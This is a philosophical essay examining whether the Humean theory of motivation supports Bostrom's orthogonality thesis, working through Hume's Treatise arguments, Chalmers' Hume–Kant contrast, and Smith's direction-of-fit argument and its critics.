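# The Humean theory of motivation and the orthogonality thesis

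## The orthogonality thesis and what it takes from Hume

The orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the thesis in this form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper on how artificial agents far more capable than people might behave. If he is right, a machine could be more intelligent than any human and still have no final goal except to increase the number of paperclips in the universe.

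The Humean theory of motivation goes back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that beliefs and reasoning cannot move anyone to act unless the person also wants something. Bostrom can use this theory to answer the objection that a machine as clever as the paperclip maker would work out that paperclips don't matter and stop making them. On Hume's view, the machine could reach that conclusion and still want to make paperclips.

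### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom's thesis relies on the statistical sense of "orthogonal", in which either of two properties can vary without the other. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a possible agent. Some of his examples are deliberately silly, such as an agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay and another that wants only to calculate digits of pi forever. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build minds like these than minds with anything like human values.

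The orthogonality thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning (working out how to achieve a goal), regardless of the goal's worth. Two equally skilled planners are therefore equally intelligent, even if one has a pointless aim and the other a noble one. Bostrom deliberately avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers build standards for good ends into it, and he wants to describe what a system could do, whether or not anyone would call it reasonable.

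Bostrom adds a few qualifications. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, since complicated goals take memory. An agent's goals also have to connect with whatever makes its decisions, or it makes little sense to call them its goals, and that connection takes some processing power. And an agent that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. These qualifications do little to weaken Bostrom's thesis, because the first two apply to unintelligent agents and he is interested in very intelligent ones. Still, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, a 2012 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher asked why, if some combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible at low levels of intelligence, some might not also be impossible at high levels.

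The thesis is also only about what is possible. Bostrom adds in a note that it does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent agent a goal of their choosing. It also does not imply that strange goals are likely. Someone could accept the thesis and still expect the machines people build to turn out decent, because of how people will build them.

Bostrom gives surprisingly little direct argument for the orthogonality thesis, considering how much rests on it. He observes that a search for the best plan can serve any goal, then turns to objections. Danaher complained that Bostrom never formally defends the claim that intelligence and final goals are independent, and only answers objections to it. When the book *Superintelligence* came out two years later, Danaher found little difference in the arguments (*Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014).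 The objections therefore matter more than usual, and the first is the one that brings in Hume.

### The objection Hume is there to block

A woman with a headache wants it gone, believes that a tablet of acetaminophen will get rid of it, and takes one. Her belief represents how things are, and her desire moves her to change them. (Philosophers use "desire" for any state that moves an agent to bring something about, so a sense of duty or a dull long-term plan counts as much as a craving does.) She wants the tablet only as a means to relief, which is her final goal. Without the headache, the same belief about acetaminophen would not move her to take a tablet.

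Nobody disputes that reasoning can produce desires of one kind. She reasoned her way to wanting the tablet. May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, uses an example like this for what the philosopher Thomas Nagel called a motivated desire, one that a person has because of her reasons and that did not simply come over her. What people do dispute is whether reasoning could ever hand her a new final goal when it starts from beliefs and nothing else. If it could, Bostrom has a problem:

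1. A sufficiently intelligent agent will come to hold certain beliefs, including true beliefs about what is good or right.
2. Anyone who holds those beliefs necessarily has some motivation to act on them.
3. So a sufficiently intelligent agent cannot have just any final goal. High intelligence rules some goals out.

Danaher calls this the motivating-belief objection. Step 1 is already contentious because it assumes that there are moral truths and that a sufficiently intelligent agent would find them. Bostrom doubts that a highly intelligent agent must have the relevant beliefs. Danaher finds this doubt odd because he cannot see how an agent could be good at means-end reasoning without being good at forming accurate beliefs.

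There is also a gap between steps 2 and 3, because a machine that was weakly motivated to be kind could still go on making paperclips. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), philosophers today seem to agree that moral motivation does not ordinarily override everything else. Danaher thinks that if moral beliefs move people at all, they ought to move them a great deal, and the objector needs something like that to be true to get from step 2 to step 3.

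Hume rejects step 2. He thinks a belief about what is good, like a belief about acetaminophen, cannot move a person by itself, and his arguments for this need their own section. Bostrom uses Hume's theory only to answer one objection to the orthogonality thesis, which doesn't prove the thesis. Bostrom also says explicitly that the thesis could hold without Hume's theory, and sketches three ways it might.

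### Four claims that pass as Humean

Philosophers use "Humean" for at least four different claims, and it is easy to defend one and then assume another without argument.

The most modest version is the weak Humean theory, which holds that every action needs a desire as well as a belief, wherever the desire came from. PhilPapers' short summary *Desire and motivation* gives the example of a woman who comes to believe that she has a moral obligation to give $200 to Oxfam. The belief makes her want to give the money, and she gives it. This fits the weak theory because she acted on a desire, but that desire came from her belief and neither arose from nor served any desire she already had. So a person can accept the weak theory and reject the view that reason only ever serves desires one already has.

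Many of Hume's opponents accept that nobody does anything intentionally without a desire to do it. May, for example, grants this but denies that the desire must always trace back to an earlier one. Neuroscience doesn't settle that dispute, because, as *Moral judgment and motivation* (May 2012) pointed out, even if all its evidence is granted, it shows only that desires precede normal action.

This is a problem for Bostrom because he seems to describe the weak version of Hume's view. In his summary, Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot motivate action and that "some desire is required". But step 2 is about beliefs that produce motivations, and an agent could fit Bostrom's summary even if its moral beliefs produced the required desire. Michael Smith, one of the three recent defenders of Hume whom Bostrom cites, thinks something close to this happens in people. *A Treatise of Humean Nature*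 (Sinhababu 2008) describes Smith's view that a person who believes she would want something if she were fully rational can come to want it because of that belief. Neil Sinhababu, who defends a much stricter theory, accuses Smith of "betraying Hume to the Kantians" in *Précis of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2018).

Bostrom could reply that he only needs it to be possible for a mind to have the moral belief and lack the desire. He writes that for Hume belief and motive are separate, and if that means either can exist without the other, such a mind is possible. But this doesn't remove the objection if moving from the belief to the desire is part of reasoning well. Such a mind would then reason badly, and the objection was about minds that reason superbly. Bostrom would have to rely on his narrow definition of intelligence and insist that the move, if it exists, is not part of means-end reasoning,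 or else deny that it exists.

That denial is the strong Humean theory, which holds that reasoning from beliefs alone never produces a new final desire, because some earlier desire must be among its starting points. Sinhababu calls this "Desire Out? Desire In!" The headache case fits, since the wish for a tablet comes from the wish for relief. The Oxfam donor, as described, does not fit. A strong Humean has to say that she already wanted something, perhaps to help people or to do her duty, and that her new belief only gave her a way to do it.

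The strong theory is about reasoning, so it allows beliefs to cause desires in other ways. For example, believing that he is ruined might make a man crave drink. Such cases do little to help the objector, who claimed that intelligence would lead an agent to better goals, because the desires a belief causes in this way depend on how the agent happens to work.

People rely on the strong theory without naming it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies to critics who expect a superintelligence to be superior at moral reasoning too. He grants that it might well be, but says it could excel at writing ethics papers and still not care about morality. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis reason that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to goals the system already has. This is the strong theory applied to every possible superintelligence.

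Instrumentalism, in the sense that matters here, is the view that practical rationality judges only whether means suit the agent's ends, never the ends themselves. It is distinct from the Humean view of motivation, although May suggests "instrumentalism" as a better name for that view. Take a man of thirty who does not care what happens to him after sixty. Suppose the strong theory is true and nothing he now wants gives him a starting point from which he could reason his way to caring. A critic can still say that his indifference is irrational, much as a phobia of moths can be irrational even if the person who has it can't argue herself out of it. Getting from the strong theory to instrumentalism therefore requires an extra principle, roughly that rationality never demands what an agent could not reach by reasoning. Sinhababu avoids the issue, on the grounds that the truth of a theory of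 motivation should not depend on any facts about what people ought to want.

Instrumentalism can't take the place of the strong theory either. If believing an act to be right always made a mind want to do it, an instrumentalist would have no objection to that desire and no grounds for predicting that it wouldn't arise. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, divides the Humean view of reasons for action into two claims. The first, which he regards as close to indisputable, is that whoever has a reason for an end also has a reason for the means to it. The second is that all such reasons start from the agent's own desires. Neither claim entails the other, and someone who thinks reason itself demands kindness can accept the first.

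The last of the four is the is-ought gap, the claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that state only facts. An instrumentalist need not accept this claim. She might think it follows from two facts alone, that Tom wants to catch the last train and that he will miss it unless he leaves now, that he ought to leave now.

A person who accepts the is-ought gap can still think that moral beliefs move people. He may hold that the wrongness of cruelty can't be derived from any ordinary facts, that people simply see it, and that seeing it is enough to make them want cruelty to stop. The gap concerns which conclusions follow from which premises, not what a belief does to the person who has it. So of the four claims, only the strong theory rules out beliefs generating final goals, and Bostrom needs it if he is to answer the objection using Hume alone, without relying on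 the definition of intelligence.

### Chalmers on Hume and Kant

Before Bostrom's paper, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) had connected Hume with the idea that intelligence and value are independent. In *The Singularity*, which discusses what might happen if machines started designing machines more intelligent than themselves, he noted that he had largely been assuming this independence. He contrasted Hume's view with that of Immanuel Kant, for whom some values are more rational than others.

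If Kant is right, and if intelligence and rationality are closely enough linked, a very intelligent system might examine the values its makers gave it and reject them as irrational. Chalmers thought this would make it harder for designers to control the values of later systems, but that those systems might have better values. Kant held that a fully rational being is fully moral, so on his view an intelligence explosion should bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would presumably be benign.

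Chalmers did not think this followed easily. Intelligence may not guarantee rationality. Kant may have meant a special sort of rationality that already includes morality, which an intelligent machine could lack. And values could depend on intelligence in some way without improving as intelligence rises. Chalmers wrote that he sympathized more with Hume than with Kant, though he could not be certain.

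Chalmers and Bostrom draw on Hume differently. Chalmers has in mind a system that can be arbitrarily *rational* and have arbitrary values, which is closer to instrumentalism than to a theory of what motivates people. Bostrom stated his thesis only about intelligence, so Kant could be right about rationality and a cunning but irrational paperclip maker would still be possible. Even so, the pairing of Hume and Kant has stuck. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) presented it to general readers, beginning with the sharp distinction Humeans draw between belief and desire.

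### Which minds the evidence covers

Chalmers raised a further doubt in a footnote. He wrote that minds of a Humean design, in which goals are independent of reasoning about facts and means, are certainly possible, at least in limited systems. But he did not find it obvious that all AIs would have this design, that human beings have it, or that it would be an effective way to build AI.

How to settle the doubt depends on whether the Humean theory is a conceptual or an empirical truth. May describes arguments of both kinds. Some philosophers argue that an explanation makes sense of an action only if it shows how the action promoted something the agent ultimately wanted. Others treat the theory as a factual claim about how motivation works. A conceptual truth about belief and desire would apply to any agent that has them, whether it runs on neurons or chips, but a finding about human brains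 would apply only to humans.

Sinhababu, whose strong theory is the one Bostrom could use, defends it as the best explanation of how human beings act, think and feel. He argues that it isn't a necessary truth by describing imaginary beings called Angels, who start with no desires at all. Whenever an Angel comes to believe that some future act would be right, an unfailing psychological process gives it a desire to do that act, and the desire then works like any other. The Angel has no hidden desire to do right before it forms the belief, since until then imagining right acts gives it no pleasure and imagining wrong ones doesn't trouble it. Sinhababu thinks the story is coherent and that the Angels' new states really are desires, which would make the strong theory at best contingently true.

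Human and animal brains differ in the reasoning they make possible, and he also allows that higher beings with brains unlike ours might be able to reason in ways we can't. A superintelligent machine could plausibly be such a being.

An Angel with a superhuman mind would be an agent for whom step 2 holds. Bostrom can accept this, because he claimed only that at each level of intelligence some possible mind keeps its goals whatever it learns, not that every mind does. Human evidence gives him some support. If people are as Sinhababu describes them, then some minds capable of physics and moral philosophy have moral beliefs that do not create desires, and step 2 is false as a claim about all minds. But human evidence can't show that such minds are possible at every level of intelligence above our own, and those are the levels that interest Bostrom. It would be odd if they stopped being possible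 somewhere past the cleverest human, but nothing in human psychology rules that out. Human evidence against Hume has the same limit. Dung points out that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI even if they are not independent in us.

A conceptual truth would avoid all this, but it is hard to find one that supports the orthogonality thesis. If a desire is any state that moves an agent, the weak theory is true almost by definition, for people and machines alike (leaving aside minds so alien that they have nothing like beliefs or desires, which Bostrom thinks possible). It is also true of the Angels, who always act on a desire but whose goals follow their moral beliefs, whatever those are. The strong theory would exclude the Angels, so anyone who wants it to hold for all possible minds has to explain why they are impossible. The theory's own defender thinks they are possible.

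## Hume's own arguments that reason cannot motivate

In "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of the second book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing what they do. Philosophers had long praised people for obeying reason and subduing their passions. Hume used "passions" for roughly what people now call emotions, feelings and desires.

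The Humean theory of motivation comes from the *Treatise*, a book Hume came to regret. In 1775 he had his publisher print a notice asking readers to take only his later works as his philosophy. According to Qu and Radcliffe, in *David Hume*, his 1757 essay reworking his account of the passions leaves out the main arguments about reason and motivation.

### Reasoning about things one doesn't care about

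By "reason" Hume meant the faculty that discovers truth and falsehood, and he thought it worked in only two ways. His main argument runs:

1. All reasoning either compares ideas, as mathematics does, or traces causes and effects in experience.
2. Comparing ideas never moves anyone by itself.
3. Tracing causes and effects never moves anyone who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect.
4. So reason alone never moves anyone to act.

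For step 2, Hume describes a merchant who adds up his accounts to learn what sum will settle his debts. The arithmetic doesn't give him the wish to settle them. For step 3, Hume describes how people come to want things. When they expect pleasure or pain from something, they feel drawn to it or averse to it. They then reason about what would bring it about or prevent it, and the feeling spreads to those causes. Hume writes that the impulse "arises not from reason, but is only directed by it". That fits the woman with the headache, whose belief about acetaminophen matters to her only because she wants relief.

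Step 3 is persuasive about the kind of reasoning Hume has in mind, but step 1 is a problem. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, calls it "a terrible premise" for this purpose, because anyone who thinks people can reason their way to new aims will say that reasoning about what to do is a third kind. Qu and Radcliffe report a similar complaint from Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard, who think reason might also recognise necessary truths that move whoever sees them. Hume never shows that his list is complete. When he considers a related suggestion in book 3, that morality might consist in some relation he has overlooked, he says he can't reply until somebody tells him what the relation is, which is a fair challenge but not a proof.

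From step 4 Hume infers that reason can't hold back a passion either. Only a contrary impulse could restrain a man bent on revenge, and if reason could supply that impulse, it could also have moved him by itself when he wasn't angry. In this passage Hume writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". According to a review of Elizabeth Radcliffe's 2018 book *Hume, Passion, and Action* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the earlier rationalists Samuel Clarke and Ralph Cudworth also thought reason needed some inclination to engage the passions. Hume was more original in arguing that reason can't control the passions without an inclination either.

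Radcliffe and McCarty think the point about contrary impulses is a better argument than the one about two kinds of reasoning, which they know critics accuse of begging the question. They expect opponents to object that judging an act wrong does produce an impulse, or that impulses don't determine what rational agents do. They reply that both objections have unsatisfying consequences. But as Hume wrote it, the argument takes step 4 as a premise, so anyone who rejected step 1 has no reason to accept it.

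### Calm passions

People seem to restrain themselves by reason every day, but Hume argues that in these cases a calm passion is restraining a violent one. Reasoning produces hardly any feeling, and neither do some desires, such as benevolence, love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for good. He concludes that people who go by how things feel mistake these calm passions for reason. On his account, when someone furious at an insult thinks it over and lets it go, a calm desire has overcome a violent one, and what we call strength of mind is the tendency of calm passions to prevail in this way.

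Hume's appeal to calm passions shows that a Humean can explain self-control, but a rationalist can explain it too. The appeal also makes Hume hard to refute, because whenever someone seems to act on reason alone, he can suppose that an unnoticed calm passion was at work. He says we know these passions more by their effects than by feeling them, but the effect here is the self-restraint itself, and both sides already agree that it happens.

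### Passions that represent nothing

Hume's other argument against a combat of reason and passion doesn't depend on impulses:

1. Only something that represents the world can disagree with truth or reason, by representing the world wrongly.
2. A passion represents nothing.
3. So no passion can disagree with truth or reason.

He supports step 2 by calling a passion "an original existence", meaning that it isn't a copy of anything else. His anger, he says, no more refers to another object than does his being thirsty, sick, or over five feet tall.

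That sounds wrong, since people are usually angry about something. Annette Baier, another Hume scholar, called the passage a "very silly paragraph". The review of Radcliffe's book credits Radcliffe with disposing of the charge that Hume overlooked or denied what emotions are about. One way to defend him is to take "represents" narrowly, as "copies", since anger at a colleague isn't a copy of the colleague. But step 1 then needs the same narrow sense, and it is far from obvious that only copies can be true or false. Cottrell's *Representation and Copying in Hume's Treatise and Later Works* also argues that interpretations built on copying don't fit what Hume says about the passions in book 2.

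Hume allows that people can call a passion unreasonable in two cases. The passion may rest on a false belief that something exists, as when a child fears a monster under the bed, or someone acting on the passion may choose means that won't achieve the end. Even then, he says, the judgment is unreasonable, not the passion. Once the person sees the mistake, the passion gives way without resistance. In Hume's example, he longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but the longing stops once someone convinces him that it isn't.

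A preference that involves neither mistake is not contrary to reason. Hume says he could, without going against reason, prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He could also choose his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, or prefer a lesser good of his own to a greater one. The man who would let the world be destroyed resembles the paperclip maker, since he may have every fact right and be superb at finding means. The example gives Bostrom a mind whose terrible preference involves no error, but it leaves open whether that preference would survive a great deal of thinking.

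Even if a passion represents nothing, it doesn't follow that no belief can produce it. Being sick, one of Hume's own comparisons, represents nothing and can't be false, yet believing that one has just eaten something rotten can make one sick. Whether a belief can cause a state is a separate question from whether the two can logically contradict each other.

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of book 3 of the *Treatise*, Hume repeats his argument about reason and passion but concludes only that reason can't produce or prevent an action "by contradicting or approving of it". He allows that reason can influence conduct when it "excites a passion by informing us of the existence of something" that the passion suits. Rachel Cohon reads the argument this way in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*. On her reading, reason can assess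 an opinion and, by endorsing it, make us adopt it, but it can't do this with a passion, because a passion contains nothing for it to assess.

If the argument works, it shows that no passion is ever the conclusion of a piece of reasoning. That doesn't show that beliefs can't cause desires. The argument also rules out something most Humeans accept, that someone who wants relief can reason her way to wanting a tablet.

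### Moral judgments and other minds

Hume wanted these results mainly for an argument about morality in book 3:

1. Moral judgments excite passions, and produce or prevent actions.
2. Reason alone can do neither.
3. So moral judgments are not conclusions of reason.

Hume bases step 1 on the observation that people often do things because they think they ought to. Qu and Radcliffe add that he means only that people typically feel some pull to do what they think right, not that they always do it.

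Cohon finds gaps in the argument. It seems to require that moral judgments move people without help from any further passion, a controversial claim that Hume never defends. He also relies on the principle that something active can't arise from something inactive, which Cohon doubts. Her example in *Hume's Morality* is a typed manuscript that falls off a desk with a loud noise. The typing produced the manuscript, and the manuscript made the noise, but it doesn't follow that the typing made the noise.

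Hume's argument offers a reply to the motivating-belief objection to Bostrom. Hume accepts that moral judgments move people, and because they do, he denies that intelligence alone could arrive at them. On his account, moral judgments depend on feelings of approval and disapproval, which in people come largely from sharing the feelings of others. A machine without such feelings could learn every fact about a murder, including what people think of it, and never condemn it in the way that moves people.

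Later in the section, which closes with the passage on "is" and "ought", Hume turns to minds in general. His opponents held that right and wrong bind every rational being, including God. Hume replies, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." To prove their view, they would have to show that knowing what is right influences every well-disposed mind, however much those minds differ. He says this would be a causal link, and people learn of causal links only through experience, which doesn't extend to all possible minds.

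This argument helps Bostrom more than the line about reason being the slave of the passions, because it applies to minds unlike ours and Bostrom needs only one possible mind that knows what is right and doesn't care. Hume also held that whatever people can conceive is possible, and such a mind is easy to conceive. But Qu and Radcliffe point out that he never explains why imagination should be a guide to possibility. His view of causes also works against him because, as Cohon notes, someone who thinks only experience reveals what causes what can't rule out in advance that some belief causes a passion.

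### Whether a belief about pleasure can start a desire

On the traditional reading of Hume, beliefs can't move people because they are products of reasoning, which can't move people either. Yet Hume says that desire and aversion arise "from the prospect of pain or pleasure", and a prospect of pleasure looks very much like a belief that something pleasant is coming. Early in the *Treatise* he says that when the idea of a past pleasure or pain returns to mind, it produces new desires and aversions. On Cohon's reading, he seems to say plainly in the section "Of the influence of belief" that beliefs about future pleasure and pain cause passions.

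Cohon's solution is to take "reason" to mean an activity, the comparing of ideas. On this reading, the activity doesn't motivate anyone, but a belief that results from it might, because the product of an activity can have effects that the activity itself does not.

Radcliffe (2012) defends the traditional reading in *The inertness of reason and Hume's legacy*. She points out that modern Humeans say that action takes both a belief and a desire, and also that beliefs don't produce desires, so Cohon's Hume wouldn't be a Humean. She grants that the *Treatise*, taken alone, can support the rival reading, but argues that the later works don't, because there Hume traces all motivation to "taste", which she takes to be different from belief. In her 2018 book she adds that when Hume describes beliefs influencing behaviour, passions or desires are always already present.

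Hume's fruit shows what separates them. A man comes to believe that a fruit is delicious and wants it. If the belief gave him the desire and no earlier desire was involved, Hume held only the weak theory. If the man had wanted pleasant things all along and the belief merely pointed him to one, Hume held the strong theory. Cohon's reading yields the weak theory and Radcliffe's the strong one. (Cohon's Hume could say that the step from belief to desire isn't reasoning, and so keep to the letter of the strong theory. But desires would still follow reliably from what people had reasoned their way to believing.)

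The text supports both readings. Hume says that the prospect of pleasure produces the desire and mentions no earlier one, which favours Cohon's. But a few paragraphs later he lists a "general appetite to good" among the calm passions, and that could easily be the earlier desire Radcliffe's reading requires. The wording alone seems to favour Cohon's, at least for the *Treatise*. Her reading doesn't help Bostrom's objector much, however, because the beliefs that clearly start desires in Hume are beliefs about pleasure and pain. A mind that took no pleasure in kindness could therefore learn all about it without gaining any new desire.

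### Whether Hume allowed any practical reasoning

Modern philosophers often use "Humean" to mean instrumentalist, but Millgram thinks Hume was not an instrumentalist. Instrumentalists accept that reason can require us to take the means to our ends, whereas Hume's arguments, if valid, show that reasoning never concludes in a desire or a decision. On this reading, he was a sceptic about all practical reasoning, including reasoning from ends to means.

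Millgram illustrates this with a case in which he wants a persimmon, knows there is one on top of the refrigerator, and has no competing desire, but never forms a wish to fetch it. He says that Hume would find no mistake here. People are built so that wanting a thing usually leads them to want the means to it, but a person built differently would not be irrational. On this reading, beliefs can still cause passions, sometimes in ways unrelated to means and ends. For example, Hume thinks that inferring what another person feels can give us a similar feeling.

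Cohon's encyclopedia article leaves open whether Hume was a sceptic about practical reason. Hume never says whether failing to take a known means to one's end is contrary to reason, and it isn't among his extreme examples. His argument that passions represent nothing favours the sceptical reading, but he left that argument out of his later book on morals. *Hume and practical reason* rejects the sceptical reading and says that its proponents start from Kantian assumptions about what practical reason must be.

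Both readings are compatible with Bostrom's position, since both leave reason unable to criticise a final goal. Millgram's explanation of why Hume believed his premises is a bigger threat to it. Hume thought of ideas as something like mental pictures, which differ in what they depict and in how vivid they are. A belief is a more vivid picture than a fancy. Desire has no place on this scale, because changing how vivid a belief or desire is doesn't turn one into the other. So desires can't be pictures, and since reasoning only works on pictures, it can't work on desires. Hume later called it an error to think that ideas of the same object can differ only in vividness. Hardly anyone now accepts this theory of ideas, and Millgram concludes that modern philosophers who reject it can't use the arguments that rest on it.

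This seems too sweeping, because we can see without a theory of mental pictures that learning how to get something doesn't move a person who has no use for it. But that observation doesn't rule out a third kind of reasoning, and Hume's reasons for ruling one out seem to depend on the theory of mental pictures. Modern Humeans who want the strong theory therefore need other arguments. Michael Smith's 1987 paper "The Humean Theory of Motivation" doesn't discuss Hume, as Millgram notes, and bases its case on how beliefs and desires fit the world.

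## The argument from how beliefs and desires fit the world

Unlike Hume, who said that a passion represents nothing, modern Humeans usually accept that desires are about things, as beliefs are. A woman who wants her headache gone wants something in particular. They argue that beliefs and desires relate to what they are about in opposite ways. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, used this contrast to argue that nobody acts without a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as perhaps the most sophisticated kind of argument for the Humean view. The argument doesn't rely on Hume's mental pictures or his claim that there are only two kinds of reasoning, so people who reject those can still accept it.

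### The shopper and the detective

The contrast goes back to *Intention* (1957), by the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose both lists say butter but the man has bought margarine. The man's list is not mistaken, so he should swap the margarine for butter rather than change the list. The detective should change "butter" to "margarine" on his own list, because his job is to record what the man bought.

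Philosophers now describe this as a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and should change when they don't match the world. Desires are like the shopping list, and the person who has them should, roughly speaking, change the world to match. This is only roughly right because, as Law (2007) points out in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, it is much less comfortable to say the world ought to match our desires than to say our beliefs ought to match the world, since there are desires nobody should satisfy.

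The two lists also differ in whether a mismatch always involves a mistake. A false belief is always a failing of some sort, but if the shop has run out of butter and the man goes home without it, nobody has made a mistake. Frost (2012) argues that the idea of direction of fit rests on a misguided symmetry, and that Anscombe was distinguishing mistakes in judgment from mistakes in performance. If so, her story is about two kinds of mistake, and it is less clear that it sorts mental states into two kinds.

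### Smith's argument from goals

Smith's argument is about motivating reasons, which are what actually moves someone to act, rather than normative reasons, which count in favour of acting. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the difference with a man standing on another person's foot. He has a normative reason to get off, but his motivating reason for staying there might be that he wants to hurt the other person and believes that this hurts. Smith's theory therefore implies nothing about whether the man's desire is good.

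Smith holds that a person has a motivating reason to do something exactly when she wants some result, believes that doing the thing would bring it about, and has put the two together in her mind. (Sinhababu thinks this demands too much belief. A man who moves his hand simply because he wants to move it need not also believe that by moving his hand he would move his hand.) The part about desire is the part that matters here, and Smith's argument for it is short. Following the layout in Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, with one step spelled out, it runs:

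1. Anyone who has a motivating reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. A state that the world must fit is a desire.
4. So anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire.

"Must fit" is still a metaphor, and Smith tries to replace it with a description of what beliefs and desires do. Let p stand for any statement. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person perceives that p is false, whereas a desire that p tends to persist and disposes the person to make p true.

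The woman with the headache believes that there is acetaminophen in the bathroom cabinet. When she opens it and finds it empty, she loses the belief. She also wants her headache to be gone. She can perceive that it isn't, but the desire remains and leads her to go to the pharmacy.

Beliefs alone don't explain the trip. A belief that her headache was gone couldn't have sent her, because the next throb would have ended it. Her belief that the pharmacy sells acetaminophen does last through the walk, but a person with no headache could hold the same belief and stay on the sofa. She kept going because she was in a state that lasted as long as her headache and pushed her towards getting rid of it. On Smith's account, that state is a desire.

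Hume's opponents will say that this leaves out the beliefs they care about. She might believe that she *ought* to get rid of the headache, because she has promised to drive a friend to the airport. She would still believe this while her head throbbed, and the belief might well lead her to go to the pharmacy. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, replies that beliefs are "in their nature unsuited to embodying the having of goals", so if she goes, a desire must have joined the belief. This seems right if no state can be both a belief and a desire. But as Bromwich and others object, a single state might be a belief that she ought to go and also dispose her to go. Smith's argument shows that one state can't fit the same content in both directions, but this does not rule out such states, which philosophers call "besires", because the two contents differ.

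### Beliefs that persist and desires that fade

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, attack the description of what beliefs and desires do. They give several cases that don't behave as Smith's account predicts:

- Fred is sure that it won't rain. He sees enormous black clouds coming and agrees that it looks like rain, but he is still sure.
- Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance could shake him.
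- Sue roots for the 49ers, an American football team, but only while they are winning. Once they start to lose, she stops wanting them to win.

If desires were the states that last despite contrary appearances, Fred would merely be wishing for dry weather, Jim would merely want two and two to make four, and Sue would never have wanted the 49ers to win. Law adds a real example of a fading desire. The economist Amartya Sen reported that Indian women typically rated their health as better than Indian men rated theirs, although it was no better. Sen suggests that the women were content with poor health because they knew they were less likely to get health care. Law's explanation is that they had lost their desire for good care because they knew they wouldn't receive it.

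According to Sobel and Copp, the deeper problem is what Smith can mean by "perceives". If perceiving that the road is wet includes believing that it is wet, then Smith has used the notion of belief to explain what a belief is. He can't drop perception from the account, in *Reason and Desire* or his other papers, because facts that a person never notices don't change her beliefs. But if perceiving only means that the road looks wet, the account is false, because an experienced driver on a hot day can see what look like puddles ahead and still believe that the road is dry. Requiring the look to count as evidence would bring back the circularity, since the driver would have to take it as evidence, and taking something as evidence is already a belief. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) lists the same circularity among the problems that threaten the strategy.

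One of Smith's possible replies relies on the word "tends". As Law explains, sugar has a disposition to dissolve in water, but it won't dissolve in water that is already saturated with sugar. Perhaps Fred's belief likewise has a disposition to disappear, but something is blocking it. Law thinks this reply fails for visual illusions. A teacher measures two lines on the board, finds them equal, and then adds the arrowheads that make one look longer. She still believes they are equal, and Law sees no reason to think her belief has any tendency to disappear. I think there is some reason, because the look of the lines would have changed her mind if she hadn't measured them.

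Smith also suggested that a person's desire for something can be seen in their willingness to buy lottery tickets that offer it as a prize. This might help with Sue's case, since she would presumably have bought a ticket when the season was going well. Sobel and Copp answer that she wanted the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest, which no lottery could offer as a prize.

A better reply is that these cases count against only half of Smith's account. Smith also says that a desire disposes a person to bring about what they want. Fred's belief survives the black clouds, but it doesn't dispose him to keep the rain away, and Jim's doesn't dispose him to make two and two equal four. Sue's desire, while it lasts, does dispose her to do what a fan can. So a Humean can give up the claim about which states vanish and which persist, and keep the claim that a goal is something that disposes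 a person to bring it about.

Sobel and Copp report that the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone didn't take Smith to be analysing the concept of belief, in which case the circularity would be harmless. They think Smith was. But his argument about motivation needs only some difference between beliefs and desires that makes desires alone suitable as goals, which is much less than an analysis. Sobel and Copp expect beliefs and desires to differ in their broader roles, and they leave open a more complicated account of those roles.

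### Several meanings of "fit"

Falling back on that half of the account exposes another weakness, because "fit" seems to need different meanings at different steps. Smith himself uses two of them. In 1987 he wrote that a belief that doesn't match the world *tends* to disappear. In *Reason and Desire* he calls the mismatch "ground for changing the belief", which means that the person has good reason to change it. But a gambler who is certain that his number will come up tonight has excellent grounds for dropping the belief and may have no tendency to drop it.

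The claim that beliefs and desires have different directions of fit is easy to accept if "fit" is about good grounds. Fred is then no longer a counterexample, because he ought to change his mind even if he won't. But step 1 of Smith's argument is about what actually moves people, and someone can have excellent grounds for changing the world and do nothing. So it's no longer clear why having a goal, in the sense that explains action, should amount to being in a state with a direction of fit in this sense.

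If "fit" is about tendencies, step 2 looks good, because a person with a goal tends to pursue it. The problem is then step 3, which says that every state that disposes a person to bring something about is a desire. If "desire" just means any such state, step 3 is true by definition, and a moral belief that moved someone to act would also count as a desire. If "desire" means something richer, step 3 needs an argument that the notion of fit doesn't supply.

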